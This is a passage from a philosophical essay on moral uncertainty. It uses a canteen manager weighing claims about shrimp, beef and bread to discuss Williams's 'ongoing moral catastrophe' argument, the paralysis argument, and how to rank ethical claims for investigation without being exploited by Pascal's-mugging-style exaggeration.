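So far the manager has weighed only one claim, but the canteen also sells beef and coffee, and somebody could make a case against either. Williams thinks a society faces so many possible charges of this kind that at least one is probably true, even if nobody has identified it yet.

### Two reasons to expect an unidentified wrong

His first reason, the Inductive Worry, is that nearly every past society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans considered themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. People today can likewise see how much their values have improved but not how much they still need to improve. The first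 generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

Bentham's Bulldog restated the argument in a 2025 post with the same title as Williams's paper. Bentham's Bulldog also argued that a society's failure to notice a wrong is poor evidence that there isn't one, because there is no record of anyone proposing to abolish slavery in the first several thousand years of civilisation. A critic on LessWrong replied that an evil nobody perceives doesn't exist, but this doesn't apply to slavery, because the slaves perceived it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people now have better information than the Vikings did, so the main danger is that they will find bad justifications for suffering they already know about. This may be true of pigs, but people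 still lack the facts about shrimp.

The second reason, the Disjunctive Worry, is that a society can go badly wrong in many ways. More than 800,000 American couples a year break solemn promises by divorcing, which would be a catastrophe if breaking faith were about as serious as doing harm. At least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the same rate as Britain, Canada or Mexico. Suppose someone considers 15 such practices and is 95% confident in each case that the practice is acceptable. If the errors are independent, her confidence that all 15 are acceptable should be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. She should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one is catastrophic, even though she would defend any of them individually.

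Linch (2019), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, points out that the sum assumes independence. The assumption makes a large difference.

| How the 15 possible errors are related | Confidence that all 15 practices are acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Each excludes all the others | 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 25% |
| Independent | 0.95<sup>15</sup> ≈ 46% |
| Three independent groups of five, each standing or falling together | 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 86% |
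| All stand or fall together | 95% |

Williams considers 46% too high, partly because the full list is longer and partly because many of the errors exclude one another. For example, a country can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But other errors are likely to occur together. Bentham's Bulldog lists twelve candidates, including both factory farming and animal slaughter, and anyone who is wrong about the first because animals matter more than she thought is probably wrong about the second too. Williams says the only way to avoid his conclusion is to find a systematic reason why moral catastrophes can't happen, such as the view that there are no moral facts. A close enough link between the errors would be a less drastic way to avoid it, though it is hard to see what could link divorce, prisons and shrimp farming that closely.

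Bentham's Bulldog supposes that people have a 90% chance of avoiding each of twelve possible evils, which gives them a 28% chance of avoiding them all if the evils are independent. The LessWrong critic also objected to these percentages, arguing that people are bad at estimating small probabilities and don't lower their estimates enough for specific, unlikely claims, so anyone can produce a high total probability by making a list. Another commenter replied that the list wasn't meant to be complete, and that with twelve independent evils, a catastrophe is as likely as not even if people are on average about 94% confident of avoiding each one.

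The critic's main complaint, that the separate probabilities must be consistent with the total probability of evil, is fair. But the critic goes too far in saying that they shouldn't add up to more than the total, because several of the evils could be real at once. If someone gives each of twelve independent items a 10% chance and also thinks there is only a 10% chance that her society is doing anything terrible, she has to change one of those figures. The list doesn't show which one, but the historical argument gives her a separate reason to raise the total.

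Neither worry does much to raise the manager's credence in the claim about shrimp. The disjunctive one starts from her credences in particular claims, so it can't be a reason to increase them, though the inductive one could be. Suppose she concludes from history that there is a 90% chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the candidates are independent. If there are only 15 candidates, she has to raise her average credence in them from 5% to about 14%. But if there are 45, an average of 5% already gives a 90% chance of at least one catastrophe, and she needn't change anything. Since nobody knows how many candidates there are, the campaigner's example of the Romans gives her little reason to raise her credence in the claim about shrimp.

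### Why she can't hedge against everything

Williams accepts that hedging can make sense for a single risk, but gives three reasons why it is a poor way to deal with many. The first is that errors often lie in opposite directions, so moving away from one means moving towards the other. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars and killing people without justification, or too few and abandoning oppressed people to tyrants.

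Abortion, too, may involve a catastrophe whichever view is right. If a foetus has as much right to life as an adult, the United States has been tolerating the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If it has no such right, about a million women a year who become pregnant by accident and raise the child may be giving up careers and education because their culture has taught them a falsehood. Bentham's Bulldog thinks abortion probably isn't murder, but would strongly support any measure that greatly reduced the number of abortions and had few drawbacks, because even a 5% chance that society is killing millions of babies is alarming. Free contraception might qualify, but Moller pointed out that a ban carries a serious moral risk of its own.

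The second reason is that precautions compete for resources. A society can't do its utmost for both the environment and the starving, and if the manager pays extra for stunned shrimp, she has less to spend on coffee from a better plantation.

The third is that nobody can take precautions against an error they haven't thought of. Williams gives an example he expects to be new to his readers. The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, might allow a dominant consciousness in one half to give orders to a subordinate consciousness in the other, though people assume that it unites the halves in one consciousness. In the worst case, there are 300 million bored and frustrated slaves in America, and nobody has tried to improve their lives. Williams adds that ignorance may not completely excuse this, since the neurological evidence has been available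 for decades. Even readers who take the idea seriously would struggle to say what precaution might help.

These limits matter most when the Disjunctive Worry is strongest. Mutually exclusive errors make a catastrophe more likely overall, but they often lie in opposite directions. A country might see a 10% chance that it fights far too many wars and a 10% chance that it fights far too few. Its chance of being catastrophically wrong is then 20%, but it has no reason to fight more or fewer. When errors are linked, a catastrophe is less likely, and a single precaution can guard against several of them. If shrimp, crabs and fish all matter for the same reason, the manager can avoid all three errors by serving a bean stew.

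### Comparing all the options

The rule "change if *pS* exceeds *c*" no longer works when changing carries a risk of a different wrong. The manager then has to add each option's cost to its expected harm under every claim she takes seriously, and choose the option with the lowest total.

Suppose she could replace the shrimp with chicken at a cost of 2, or with beans at a cost of 10, and somebody else has told her chicken farming is a catastrophe. As in the first canteen example, she gives the shrimp claim a credence of 5% and stakes of 300, so keeping the shrimp has an expected harm of 15. In the first case below, she gives the chicken claim the same credence and stakes. In the second, she is 30% confident that serving chicken is wrong, but the canteen would use far fewer chickens than shrimp, so the stakes are only 20 and the expected harm is 6.

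| Option | Cost | Expected harm, first case | Total, first case | Expected harm, second case | Total, second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the shrimp | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Switch to chicken | 2 | 15 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| Switch to beans | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the first case, the risks of shrimp and chicken cancel out. If those were her only options, she should keep the shrimp because it is cheaper, even though she has found no flaw in the campaigner's argument. But serving beans avoids both risks and is the best choice. In the second case, the risks don't cancel out. Switching to chicken removes 9 units of expected harm at a cost of 2, so it is the best option, even though she is six times as confident in the claim against chicken as in the claim against shrimp.

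On some questions, such as how many wars to fight, there is no option that avoids both risks, as beans do. A government can only compare the two risks as well as it can, and if they are equal it should decide on other grounds.

Opposed risks give people another way to exploit the manager. A shrimp supplier who hears that she is thinking of switching to beans could tell her that bean farming does enormous harm. He would be using the many-gods objection to keep her business. His claim deserves the same scrutiny as the chicken wholesaler's, even though he, unlike the wholesaler, wants her to carry on as before.

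### Trying to avoid every possible harm

Williams argues that even if every choice might be catastrophic, a society should not try to be safe by doing only what it needs to survive, or by letting itself die out. His reasons are that some catastrophes consist in failing to help people, and that a society living so cautiously would never learn anything, leaving its children as ignorant as itself.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that two widely held moral principles lead to almost the same policy. The first is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it. The second is that they are also stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. Together these principles explain why most people think that a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may not run over someone in the way. MacAskill and Mogensen consider the conclusion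 absurd, and therefore a reason to doubt the principles.

The argument combines these principles with a fact about conception. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds will probably change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so the trip may well affect who is born. The trip then contributes to everything that person does, including having children. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal. Eventually, some people will die who would have lived if the shopper had stayed at home, and others will live who would have died.

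Suppose that a shopping trip eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100, and that a death the shopper causes counts twice as much as a death she prevents. The trip scores 100 − 200 = −100, and the benefit of buying a carton of milk is too small to make up the difference. If she stays at home, people still die and others are still saved, but she merely allows it, so the harms and benefits cancel. MacAskill and Mogensen compare her to someone who gets a dollar for shaking a box containing two enchanted dice, where a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills somebody. According to the principles, she shouldn't shake the box or go shopping.

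In response to the objection that people aren't responsible for effects they can't foresee, MacAskill and Mogensen ask what would make an effect foreseeable. If its probability has to exceed some fixed threshold, someone would be allowed to press a button for a modest benefit even if the chance of it killing a million people was just below that threshold. They also deny that it matters if other people's choices come between the trip and the deaths, since an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator shares in doing the harm. Nor, they argue, does it matter how complicated the chain of causes is. If a magician's box contains millions of unknown mechanisms and pressing a button on it kills a man in the front row, whoever pressed the button has killed him.

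Another reply is that the trip is fair to everyone in advance, because it is no more likely to harm any particular person than to help them. The counterexample is an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everybody in the town might be safer with such an ambulance, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it. Their objection depends heavily on this one intuition, and anyone who would accept using the ambulance can still give the reply.

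They are less sure that sitting still is the way to avoid doing harm. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman who will suffocate unless he moves, he does harm by staying put and doesn't merely allow her to die. But they suspect that any alternative, such as a life of giving in to every impulse and never planning anything, would be almost as bad as sitting still.

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the doctrine of double effect could solve the problem. The doctrine holds that intending a harm, or using it as a means, is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. The shopper doesn't intend any deaths, so she may go. But the driver hurrying to the beach doesn't intend to kill the person in his way either. Anyone who wants to forbid what he does needs a further principle, and that principle may bring the paralysis back. Chappell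 suspects that people object to the driver mainly because they can picture his victim, which isn't a good reason to count one death more than another.

The essay *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* questions the size of the asymmetry. If most lives contain far more good than harm, affecting who is born may be permissible even when harms count several times as much as benefits. Having a child has the same sort of unpredictable effects as driving to the shops, and most people who accept the two principles don't think having children is wrong. The essay also gives the example of a driver who cuts in front of a man on his way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes later and goes slightly differently, but the driver hasn't harmed the people in the bank.

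The robbery case is the more persuasive of the two, though it isn't quite parallel, because a trip to the supermarket can change who the victims are and the delay doesn't. Still, if the delay had made the robber choose another bank, few people would blame the driver for what happened there. The two principles may need a narrower idea of "doing harm" than the paralysis argument assumes, though it is hard to define one under which the man who presses the magician's button still acts wrongly.

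MacAskill and Mogensen suggest a different solution: spending one's whole life trying to improve the very long-term future, so that the good one aims at is on the same scale as the unforeseen harm. They admit that this is extraordinarily demanding. According to *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, it also wouldn't work, because anything that helps humanity survive also raises the chance of suffering on an astronomical scale. Anyone who gives much more weight to harms than to benefits would have to put avoiding that risk ahead of almost everything else.

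The manager can choose a menu without settling this. The paralysis argument is at most a reason to close the canteen. The unforeseeable harms are no reason to prefer either beans or shrimp, because serving beans would affect who meets whom in the queue just as much as serving shrimp would.

### Preparing for a wrong that nobody has identified

Williams suggests hedging against moral catastrophe in general. Whatever the wrong turns out to be, people will have to recognise it and then stop doing it, and they can make both steps easier now.

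Recognising a moral catastrophe requires both factual and moral inquiry, and the people doing each have to talk to one another. Suppose a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make a net that doesn't kill them. Dolphins benefit only once somebody combines this knowledge and persuades the fishermen or a legislature to act on it. Williams therefore wants a society in which true ideas spread and false ones die out, and he doubts that America is one, given how many people there reject evolution.

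Stopping a moral catastrophe requires spare resources and institutions that can change. If America gave up meat, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, and a poor or heavily indebted country might be unable to afford such a change. A town that people can cross only by car would have to be almost entirely rebuilt if using private cars turned out to be wrong. Laws can also be hard to change. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which, if the states had ratified it, would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. Williams prefers laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

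He thinks this work is urgent even though it doesn't directly end any wrong. Going shopping isn't wrong in itself, but a man who notices that his homicidal thoughts are getting worse ought to see a psychiatrist instead. Similarly, a society that expects to go on doing wrong ought to act now to stop itself.

More controversially, he thinks that because it was worth fighting wars to end slavery and the Holocaust, ending an unidentified wrong of similar size justifies a sacrifice on the scale of a war. People might have to live more austerely to pay for science and education, and accept less privacy so that researchers could collect more data. Doctors might concentrate on keeping people productive instead of prolonging the lives or easing the suffering of the old and dying, and schools might concentrate on the most talented children.

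But the soldiers who fought slavery knew what they were trying to stop. Suppose there is a 54% chance that a society is victimising a million people a year, and a 1% chance that a research programme would end the wrong ten years sooner. The programme would then spare 0.54 × 0.01 × 10 million = 54,000 victims in expectation. That would justify a lot of spending, but a major war can easily kill more people. With a 20% chance of success, the programme would spare about 1.1 million. So the case for a war-scale sacrifice depends on how well the measures work. Williams recommends them only if there is reason to think they would be effective, and leaves that question to sociologists.

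He also concedes that the measures might be wrongs that later generations have to reverse. This is the first limit he places on hedging, and it seems especially serious here because neglecting dying patients is a known harm to identifiable people. The argument is also easy to abuse. The manager can look up the studies on shrimp, but nobody can check a claim about a catastrophe that nobody has identified, so an official who wanted more access to people's private lives could cite such a claim indefinitely.

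Linch accepts most of the paper but doubts that the whole world can save up for a moral emergency, since people and governments save mainly by investing in or lending to one another. A commenter replied that governments could at least keep their debts low, but guessed that this reason justified lowering debt by only about five percentage points, because governments could also raise taxes once they discovered the emergency. In 2021 Linch added the more serious criticism that a society that can change quickly can also change for the worse, doing horrifying new things in the name of good, and that some of those changes may be hard to undo.

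This is a good reason to be wary of Williams's dislike of rigid constitutions. Rigidity would have helped the Corwin Amendment protect slavery from future majorities, but it also makes the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, hard to repeal. Another objection on LessWrong is that some apparent evils may be "Chesterton's fences", practices that serve a purpose their critics haven't understood, and that societies without them may have destroyed themselves. Nobody would want to defend slavery that way, but the objection does suggest trying reforms where people can reverse them.

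Bentham's Bulldog puts less emphasis on speed and more on thinking before taking large steps. People built the first factory farm without reflecting first, and the post warns against making the same mistake with digital minds, which companies may soon create in enormous numbers. This advice avoids most of Linch's worry and fits well with faster inquiry, since people can do research quickly and still be slow to do anything irreversible.

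The manager can follow the modest part of this advice without making sacrifices on the scale of a war. She can buy shrimp on a three-month contract instead of a five-year one, keep a little money in reserve, and have the cooks learn some dishes that contain no animals. The shorter contract may cost slightly more, but it lets her stop buying shrimp within three months if the campaigner is right. If the real problem turns out to be the coffee, she will still have the reserve to help deal with it.

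## Which claims to investigate first

A three-month contract gives the manager time to find out whether the campaigner is right about shrimp. But other people have complained about the beef and the bread, and she has only one free afternoon a month. She needs a way to choose which claim to look into first and what to do about the others in the meantime.

### A queue ordered by probability

One policy is to put every claim that one is causing a moral catastrophe in a queue. When a person following this policy has time, she examines the claim she thinks most likely to be true, regardless of how much harm people allege in the others. She never complies just because somebody alleges a catastrophe.

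In *All of WSCFriedman's Comments + Replies*, WSCFriedman, an Effective Altruism Forum reader who eats meat, describes keeping such a queue. The commenter won't change a habit merely because it might be a moral catastrophe, since anyone could then extort changes by making the accusation. WSCFriedman will investigate animal welfare seriously only when there is time and energy to be fair to both sides, but is glad to receive evidence before then. The question of which religion, if any, is true came first. Judging from another comment, the reason seems to be that an afterlife could bring infinite happiness or misery, so stakes may have influenced even this queue.

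The comments responded to a short story, entered in the EA Forum's *Creative Writing Contest*, in which a town in 2167 debates removing the statue of a cancer researcher because he ate meat. The commenter felt threatened by the story and thought that was a bad state in which to change one's mind. That is a reasonable argument for putting off an investigation, but delaying favors current practice. In the meantime, the commenter followed trusted authorities, who ate meat, and the manager will likewise keep serving shrimp.

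Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) that nearly everyone is better off, nearly all the time, not taking ideas seriously. He says taking ideas seriously should at least be the last skill they learn, after all the skills that help them tell which ideas are correct. A queue of claims to investigate might suit someone who hasn't yet learned all those skills, because she can practise judging claims before she acts on any.

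Postponing a claim is also different from rejecting it. According to *A principled conservative impulse*, people with limited time may set some moral challenges aside to work on more pressing ones, but should be wary of dismissing a strongly supported view merely because it sounds weird. Past generations thought many important moral truths ridiculous. So the manager may put a strange claim near the back of the queue if she has little evidence for it, but she shouldn't leave it out just because it's strange.

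### What an investigation is worth

The main alternative is to start with the investigation that has the highest expected value. If she would otherwise carry on as before, that value is

*p* × *d* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c* − *i*.

If the claim is true, *d* is the chance that the inquiry reveals this, and *H* is the harm she then averts, minus what she loses by changing. If the claim is false, *f* is the chance that the inquiry wrongly convinces her and she gives up *c* for nothing. In either case, she gives up *i* to carry out the inquiry.

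Suppose she is 20% confident that serving beef does a million units of harm. Suppose also that changing the menu costs the equivalent of 1,000 units, and that a study costs 100 and would detect a true claim half the time and wrongly support a false one 5% of the time. The study's expected benefit from detecting a true claim is 0.2 × 0.5 × 999,000 = 99,900. False alarms cost 0.8 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 40 on average. Subtracting that and the cost of the study leaves a net value of 99,760.

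But under the rule that she should change whenever *pS* exceeds *c*, she should stop serving beef now. That would be worth 0.2 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 199,000, about twice as much as the study. Once she had stopped, a study could save her at most 1,000, by showing that beef was harmless. Nearly all of the study's value of 99,760 therefore comes from her refusal to act until she has investigated.

Nothing about the beef justifies that refusal, so if it is justified, it must be because a manager who complied with every such claim would attract false ones. That is a reason not to comply with people merely because they name a harm, but a much weaker reason to wait when her 20% rests on evidence she has checked herself.

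### Three claims

Now suppose she has two more claims to consider. She gives the campaigner's claim about shrimp a probability of 2%, with stakes of 100 million if it is true. A stranger has written to say that baking kills billions of yeast cells in every loaf and that they all suffer. She gives this claim a probability of one in a million, with stakes of 10<sup>15</sup> if it is true.

| Claim | *p* | *S* | *pS* | *pS* with harm capped at 100 million |
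| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (beef) | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| B (shrimp) | 2% | 100 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| C (bread) | 0.0001% | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 billion | 100 |

If she goes by probability, she studies the beef first, then the shrimp, then the bread. Going by stakes or uncapped expected value reverses that order. If she uses expected value but caps the harm at 100 million, the order is shrimp, beef, bread.

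If the three studies are equally accurate and cost the same, the value of investigating follows the same pattern. Without a cap, studying the bread is worth about 500 million, studying the shrimp about a million and studying the beef about 100,000. With the cap, the bread study is worth −100. It would avert an expected harm of only 50, and the expected loss from false alarms cancels out that benefit, leaving only the cost of the study.

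She could be wrong about the right cap by a factor of a thousand and still study the claims in the same order, because any cap between 10 million and 200 billion puts the shrimp first and the bread last. Below 10 million, the cap brings the shrimp's stakes so close to the beef's that the beef comes first, as it does in the queue ordered by probability. Above 200 billion, the bread moves ahead of the beef, and above two trillion it comes first.

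She might instead lower her credence as the stakes rise. In a comment about mugging cases in *All of Richard Y Chappell🔸's Comments + Replies*, Chappell says he is inclined to treat astronomical stakes as implying a proportionately negligible probability. If she kept her probability for the beef claim and lowered the others in proportion to their stakes, the shrimp claim would get 0.2% and the bread claim one in five billion. All three would then have a *pS* of 200,000, and she could begin with whichever was easiest to check. But her 2% for shrimp rests partly on biological evidence, and she shouldn't lower it tenfold just because the canteen uses a lot of them. The penalty suits the bread claim better, because there is no such evidence for yeast.

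### The case for going by probability

Under this policy, a liar can't change the menu by alleging a catastrophe, but he may still waste the manager's time. If she chooses which claims to investigate by their stakes or by uncapped expected value, she will spend this year studying yeast. Next year somebody will tell her that pepper is a thousand times worse, so she will study pepper next and never get to the shrimp.

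Even people telling the truth about a harm have a motive to exaggerate it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* asked why someone who really could destroy huge populations wouldn't overstate that power by a factor of ten or a hundred and demand six dollars, or ten, instead of five. The commenter concluded that a number too large to confirm or properly imagine is irrelevant. Another reader replied that a liar can make up a figure instead of multiplying a real one. Both remarks are reasons not to use the stated number to decide which claims to investigate first.

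Raising the manager's credence is harder than inflating the alleged harm, and doing it honestly also helps her. To raise the shrimp claim from 2% to about 17%, the campaigner has to find evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The manager would want that evidence whatever order she investigated claims in. Evidence can make a 2% claim at most fifty times as probable, whereas anyone can multiply the alleged harm by a billion in a sentence.

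A claim that reaches the front of the queue gets investigated, which honest campaigners want and most liars don't. A wholesaler who has invented a story about beef gains nothing if the manager spends six afternoons finding out that he invented it. This helps protect her from false claims whichever order she uses, but it works best when she can tell a true claim from a false one. It fails against someone who only wants to cause delay. A shrimp supplier might send her a series of plausible complaints about other dishes so that she never has time to investigate the shrimp.

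She can safely make the policy public, which isn't always true of a policy on threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents who can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. If the target is sure to refuse, the threatener has nothing to gain and might give up. But the threatener might instead commit to carrying out the threat, and the target, foreseeing this, might give in. Someone who alleges an existing harm can't use this tactic, because his commitments don't affect whether shrimp are already suffering.

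Going by probability can also agree with going by the value of investigating. Suppose she sets a minimum size of harm and treats every claim above it as equally grave, with a value of *G*. Suppose also that the claims are equally easy to check and would cost the same to act on. The value of investigating any of them is then

*p* × [*d*(*G* − *c*) + *fc*] − (*fc* + *i*).

Only *p* differs from claim to claim, and the part in square brackets is positive whenever the harm exceeds the cost of changing. More probable claims are therefore more worth investigating, so the two orders are the same.

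The manager might treat the claims as equally grave because she can't estimate the stakes. Every moral catastrophe is serious and large by definition, but she may have no idea whether a wrong done to shrimp would be ten times worse than a wrong done to cattle or a tenth as bad. In that case, ranking the claims by probability is a good approximation. If she knows that one harm is a hundred times larger than another, though, she would ignore useful information by ranking on probability alone.

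### When a grave claim has to wait

If she goes by probability, she studies the beef claim before the shrimp claim. Suppose the stakes in the table are yearly, and each study would take six months and settle its question. If she studies beef first, the beef continues for half a year and the shrimp for a whole year, so the expected harm is 100,000 + 2,000,000 = 2.1 million. If she studies shrimp first, the expected harm is 1,000,000 + 200,000 = 1.2 million. Going by probability therefore adds 900,000 to the expected harm.

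Barrington objected to decision rules that ignore small probabilities because agents who follow them don't care how bad an outcome is once its probability is below the threshold. Investigating claims in order of probability alone has the same fault at every level of probability. The shrimp claim comes after the beef claim whether its alleged harm is a hundred or a hundred million.

The manager has one afternoon a month and each study takes six, so she can finish two studies a year. If three new claims as probable as the one about beef arrive every year, she will never get to a claim with a probability of 2%. The additional moral inquiry Williams calls for would shorten the queue, but a canteen can't free up many afternoons.

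High probability can also make an investigation pointless. The commenter who asked about exaggeration imagined two muggers who each demand ten dollars. One has a home-made, single-shot pistol that will quite likely miss or cause only a minor wound. The other has no visible weapon but claims to have a friend nearby who is a professional sniper. If she exists, a victim who refuses will almost certainly die. A victim with time to check one thing should look for the sniper, because he can already see the pistol. Similarly, if the manager is 99% sure that a practice is a grave wrong, she should stop doing it rather than put that off with further study.

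The time each investigation takes also matters. Suppose one practice has an expected harm of *x* a month and takes *t* months to investigate, and another has an expected harm of *y* a month and takes *u* months. If she starts with the first practice, the total expected harm while she waits for each answer is *xt* + *y*(*t* + *u*). In the other order, it is *yu* + *x*(*t* + *u*). Starting with the first is better when *yt* < *xu*, or equivalently when *x*/*t* > *y*/*u*. So she should start with the claim that has the most expected monthly harm for each month of work.

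An unlikely claim that can be settled quickly can therefore come before a much more probable one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the canteen's rice comes from a farm that uses forced labour, with stakes of a million a year, and a ten-minute phone call would settle it. The expected harm is 10,000 a year. Ten minutes is one twenty-fourth of a four-hour afternoon, so the call addresses 240,000 of expected harm per afternoon, compared with about 33,000 for the beef study. She should make the call first, even though the claim about beef is twenty times as likely to be true.

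If a study might be inconclusive, she also has to multiply by the chance that it would confirm the claim if it were true. Suppose her doubts about beef are mostly factual and a study would detect a wrong 60% of the time, but her doubts about shrimp are mostly moral and six afternoons of reading would settle them only 5% of the time. Studying beef then averts an expected 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 120,000, and studying shrimp averts 0.02 × 0.05 × 100,000,000 = 100,000. Beef now comes first because its higher probability and higher chance of detection together outweigh its smaller stakes.

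### Moving up the queue without evidence

People can move a claim up or down the ranking by rewording it. If a campaigner combines fifteen independent claims that are each 2% likely into "at least one of these dishes is a catastrophe", the combined claim has a probability of 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or about 26%, which puts it ahead of the claim about the beef. The claim that some unidentified catastrophe is under way could rank above both, and the manager would not know how to investigate it.

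The trick also works in reverse. A beef supplier could point out that the worst of the harm might come from dehorning, transport, slaughter or any of seven other causes. If these are equally likely and only one can be the worst, the 20% claim becomes ten 2% claims, none of which ranks ahead of the one about shrimp.

Ranking claims by value per hour of investigation removes most of the advantage of combining them. The combined claim about fifteen dishes is more likely to be true than any one of its parts, but she would need about fifteen studies to examine it. Listing questions instead of claims also helps. One study of pain in crustaceans might bear on the shrimp, the crab cakes and the prawn curry, so its place on the list should depend on all the harm it could help her avert, regardless of how many complaints people have made.

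The wholesaler can manipulate her credence too, by mentioning only the studies that raise it. She may discover this when she investigates, but by then she will have used up her afternoons.

The manager can also manipulate the queue herself. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* observes that people are much more likely to call an argument a Pascal's wager when its conclusion would require them to change their lives, even if the risk is around 10%. Nobody makes that complaint about the argument that the war in Ukraine is bad partly because it might lead to nuclear war. A manager who makes money on shrimp might give the claim about shrimp a 2% probability when a stranger with the same evidence would give it 10%. If the queue depends only on her own probability estimates, a little self-deception is enough to keep a claim that would cost her money at the back. One remedy is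 to ask somebody with no stake in the menu to estimate the probabilities.

### Repairing the queue

A minimum size of harm keeps out complaints that are probably true but trivial. Without one, a 90% chance that the canteen's napkins are slightly wasteful would be investigated before the beef, and the shrimp supplier could fill the queue with such complaints. The manager has to judge the size herself, using delivery notes and other facts she can check, or people will claim whatever figure gets their complaints in. The minimum doesn't move the shrimp claim ahead of the beef, though, because the beef is above it too.

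She could give some weight to stakes by sorting them into coarse bands. For example, harms from one to ten million could count as 1, harms from ten to 100 million as 10, and anything from 100 million up as 100. Multiplying by probability gives the beef 0.2, the shrimp 2 and the bread 0.0001, which ranks them in the same order as the cap did. She needs to multiply because if she took the highest band first and used probability only to rank claims within it, the bread would come before the beef.

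With bands, she doesn't have to know the stakes precisely, and nobody gains by claiming 10<sup>15</sup> instead of 100 million. But someone whose harm is really nine million has a strong reason to call it ten million, because this multiplies the score by ten. A smooth cap doesn't have these jumps. Another approach is to discount rough figures, as Karnofsky suggested. In an exchange with Chappell, Vasco Grilo compares this to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Larger estimated effects usually vary more, so they get less weight.

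Setting aside a fixed amount of time limits how much she can lose, however many strangers write to her about yeast and pepper. She might use ten of her twelve afternoons for the main queue and keep two for claims that are improbable but would be very grave if true, choosing among them at random so that nobody can get ahead by claiming a bigger number. Two afternoons aren't enough for a full study, but they may show whether a claim deserves one. The weakness is that an honest stranger's chance of being chosen falls as the number of liars grows.

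Uncapped expected value would not allow such a limit. If a study of the bread is worth 500 million, she should neglect the rest of her job to do it. She therefore has to set the budget by judging how much of her life she should give to these questions, because she can't calculate it from the formula.

Cheap, reversible precautions reduce the harm done before she investigates a claim. She might pay for stunned shrimp, or serve the beef once a fortnight instead of once a week. If a precaution costs 100 and removes a tenth of the harm, its expected benefit is 20,000 for beef and 200,000 for shrimp, so it is well worth taking in both cases.

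For the bread, however, the same calculation gives a benefit of 100 million. A liar who can't get her to stop baking could still get a hundred small concessions from her, one at a time. She needs a minimum credence for precautions, perhaps one in 1,000, and a limit on what she spends on them in total. Similarly, Birch's framework makes an animal a candidate for precautions based on the evidence that it is sentient, not the number farmed.

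Precautions can also last too long. If the manager buys stunned shrimp and feels she has dealt with the matter, she may never do the study, so she should set a date for reviewing the precaution. She also has to be able to undo it, so she could switch suppliers for three months but shouldn't tear out the kitchen's only grill.

### The credence at which she will act

Finally, she should state in advance how confident she must become before she changes the menu. Otherwise she can always put off the change by finding one more question to investigate. Suppose she settles on 10%, provided that she has checked the evidence behind the claim. The studies described earlier are ten times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, so a positive result multiplies the odds by ten. One positive study would raise her confidence in the claim about shrimp from 2% to about 17%, and she should then stop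 serving them.

She already gives the claim about beef a 20% chance of being true. If that figure rests on evidence she has checked, she should act on the claim now and spend her next six afternoons investigating the claim about shrimp. If it is only an impression from a conversation, she should check the main facts first, which may take much less time than a full study.

She would need six positive studies in a row, each independent of the others, before she stopped serving bread. If yeast suffers, the chance of getting them is one in 64, so without a cap the investigation is still worth about 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>/64, or roughly 16 million, compared with about a million for the shrimp. A stated credence therefore keeps her from dropping bread on the stranger's word, but she also needs a cap, bands or a budget to limit the afternoons she spends investigating such claims.

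Any threshold she chooses will look arbitrary. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* makes this complaint about thresholds in general, since a critic can always ask why one isn't ten times higher or lower. Setting a threshold beforehand is still useful, because it stops her from raising the required credence when she sees how much money she would lose. She might tell the campaigner her threshold for the same reason.

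Requiring the same credence for every claim is harder to defend. At a credence of 9%, she would keep serving shrimp, accepting an expected harm of nine million to avoid a cost of 1,000. Fear of exploitation might justify that if she had only the campaigner's estimate of the stakes, but not if she had verified them herself. So the credence she requires should fall as the harm she can verify rises, and it should be lower for cheap changes than for expensive ones. If she required only 1% for a verified harm of 100 million, and had checked the evidence behind her 2% credence, she would have to stop serving shrimp before studying them further.

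The stranger who wrote about the yeast has verified only that there is a lot of it. The manager can reply briefly, saying what kind of evidence would change her mind, and keep baking bread until the stranger finds some.
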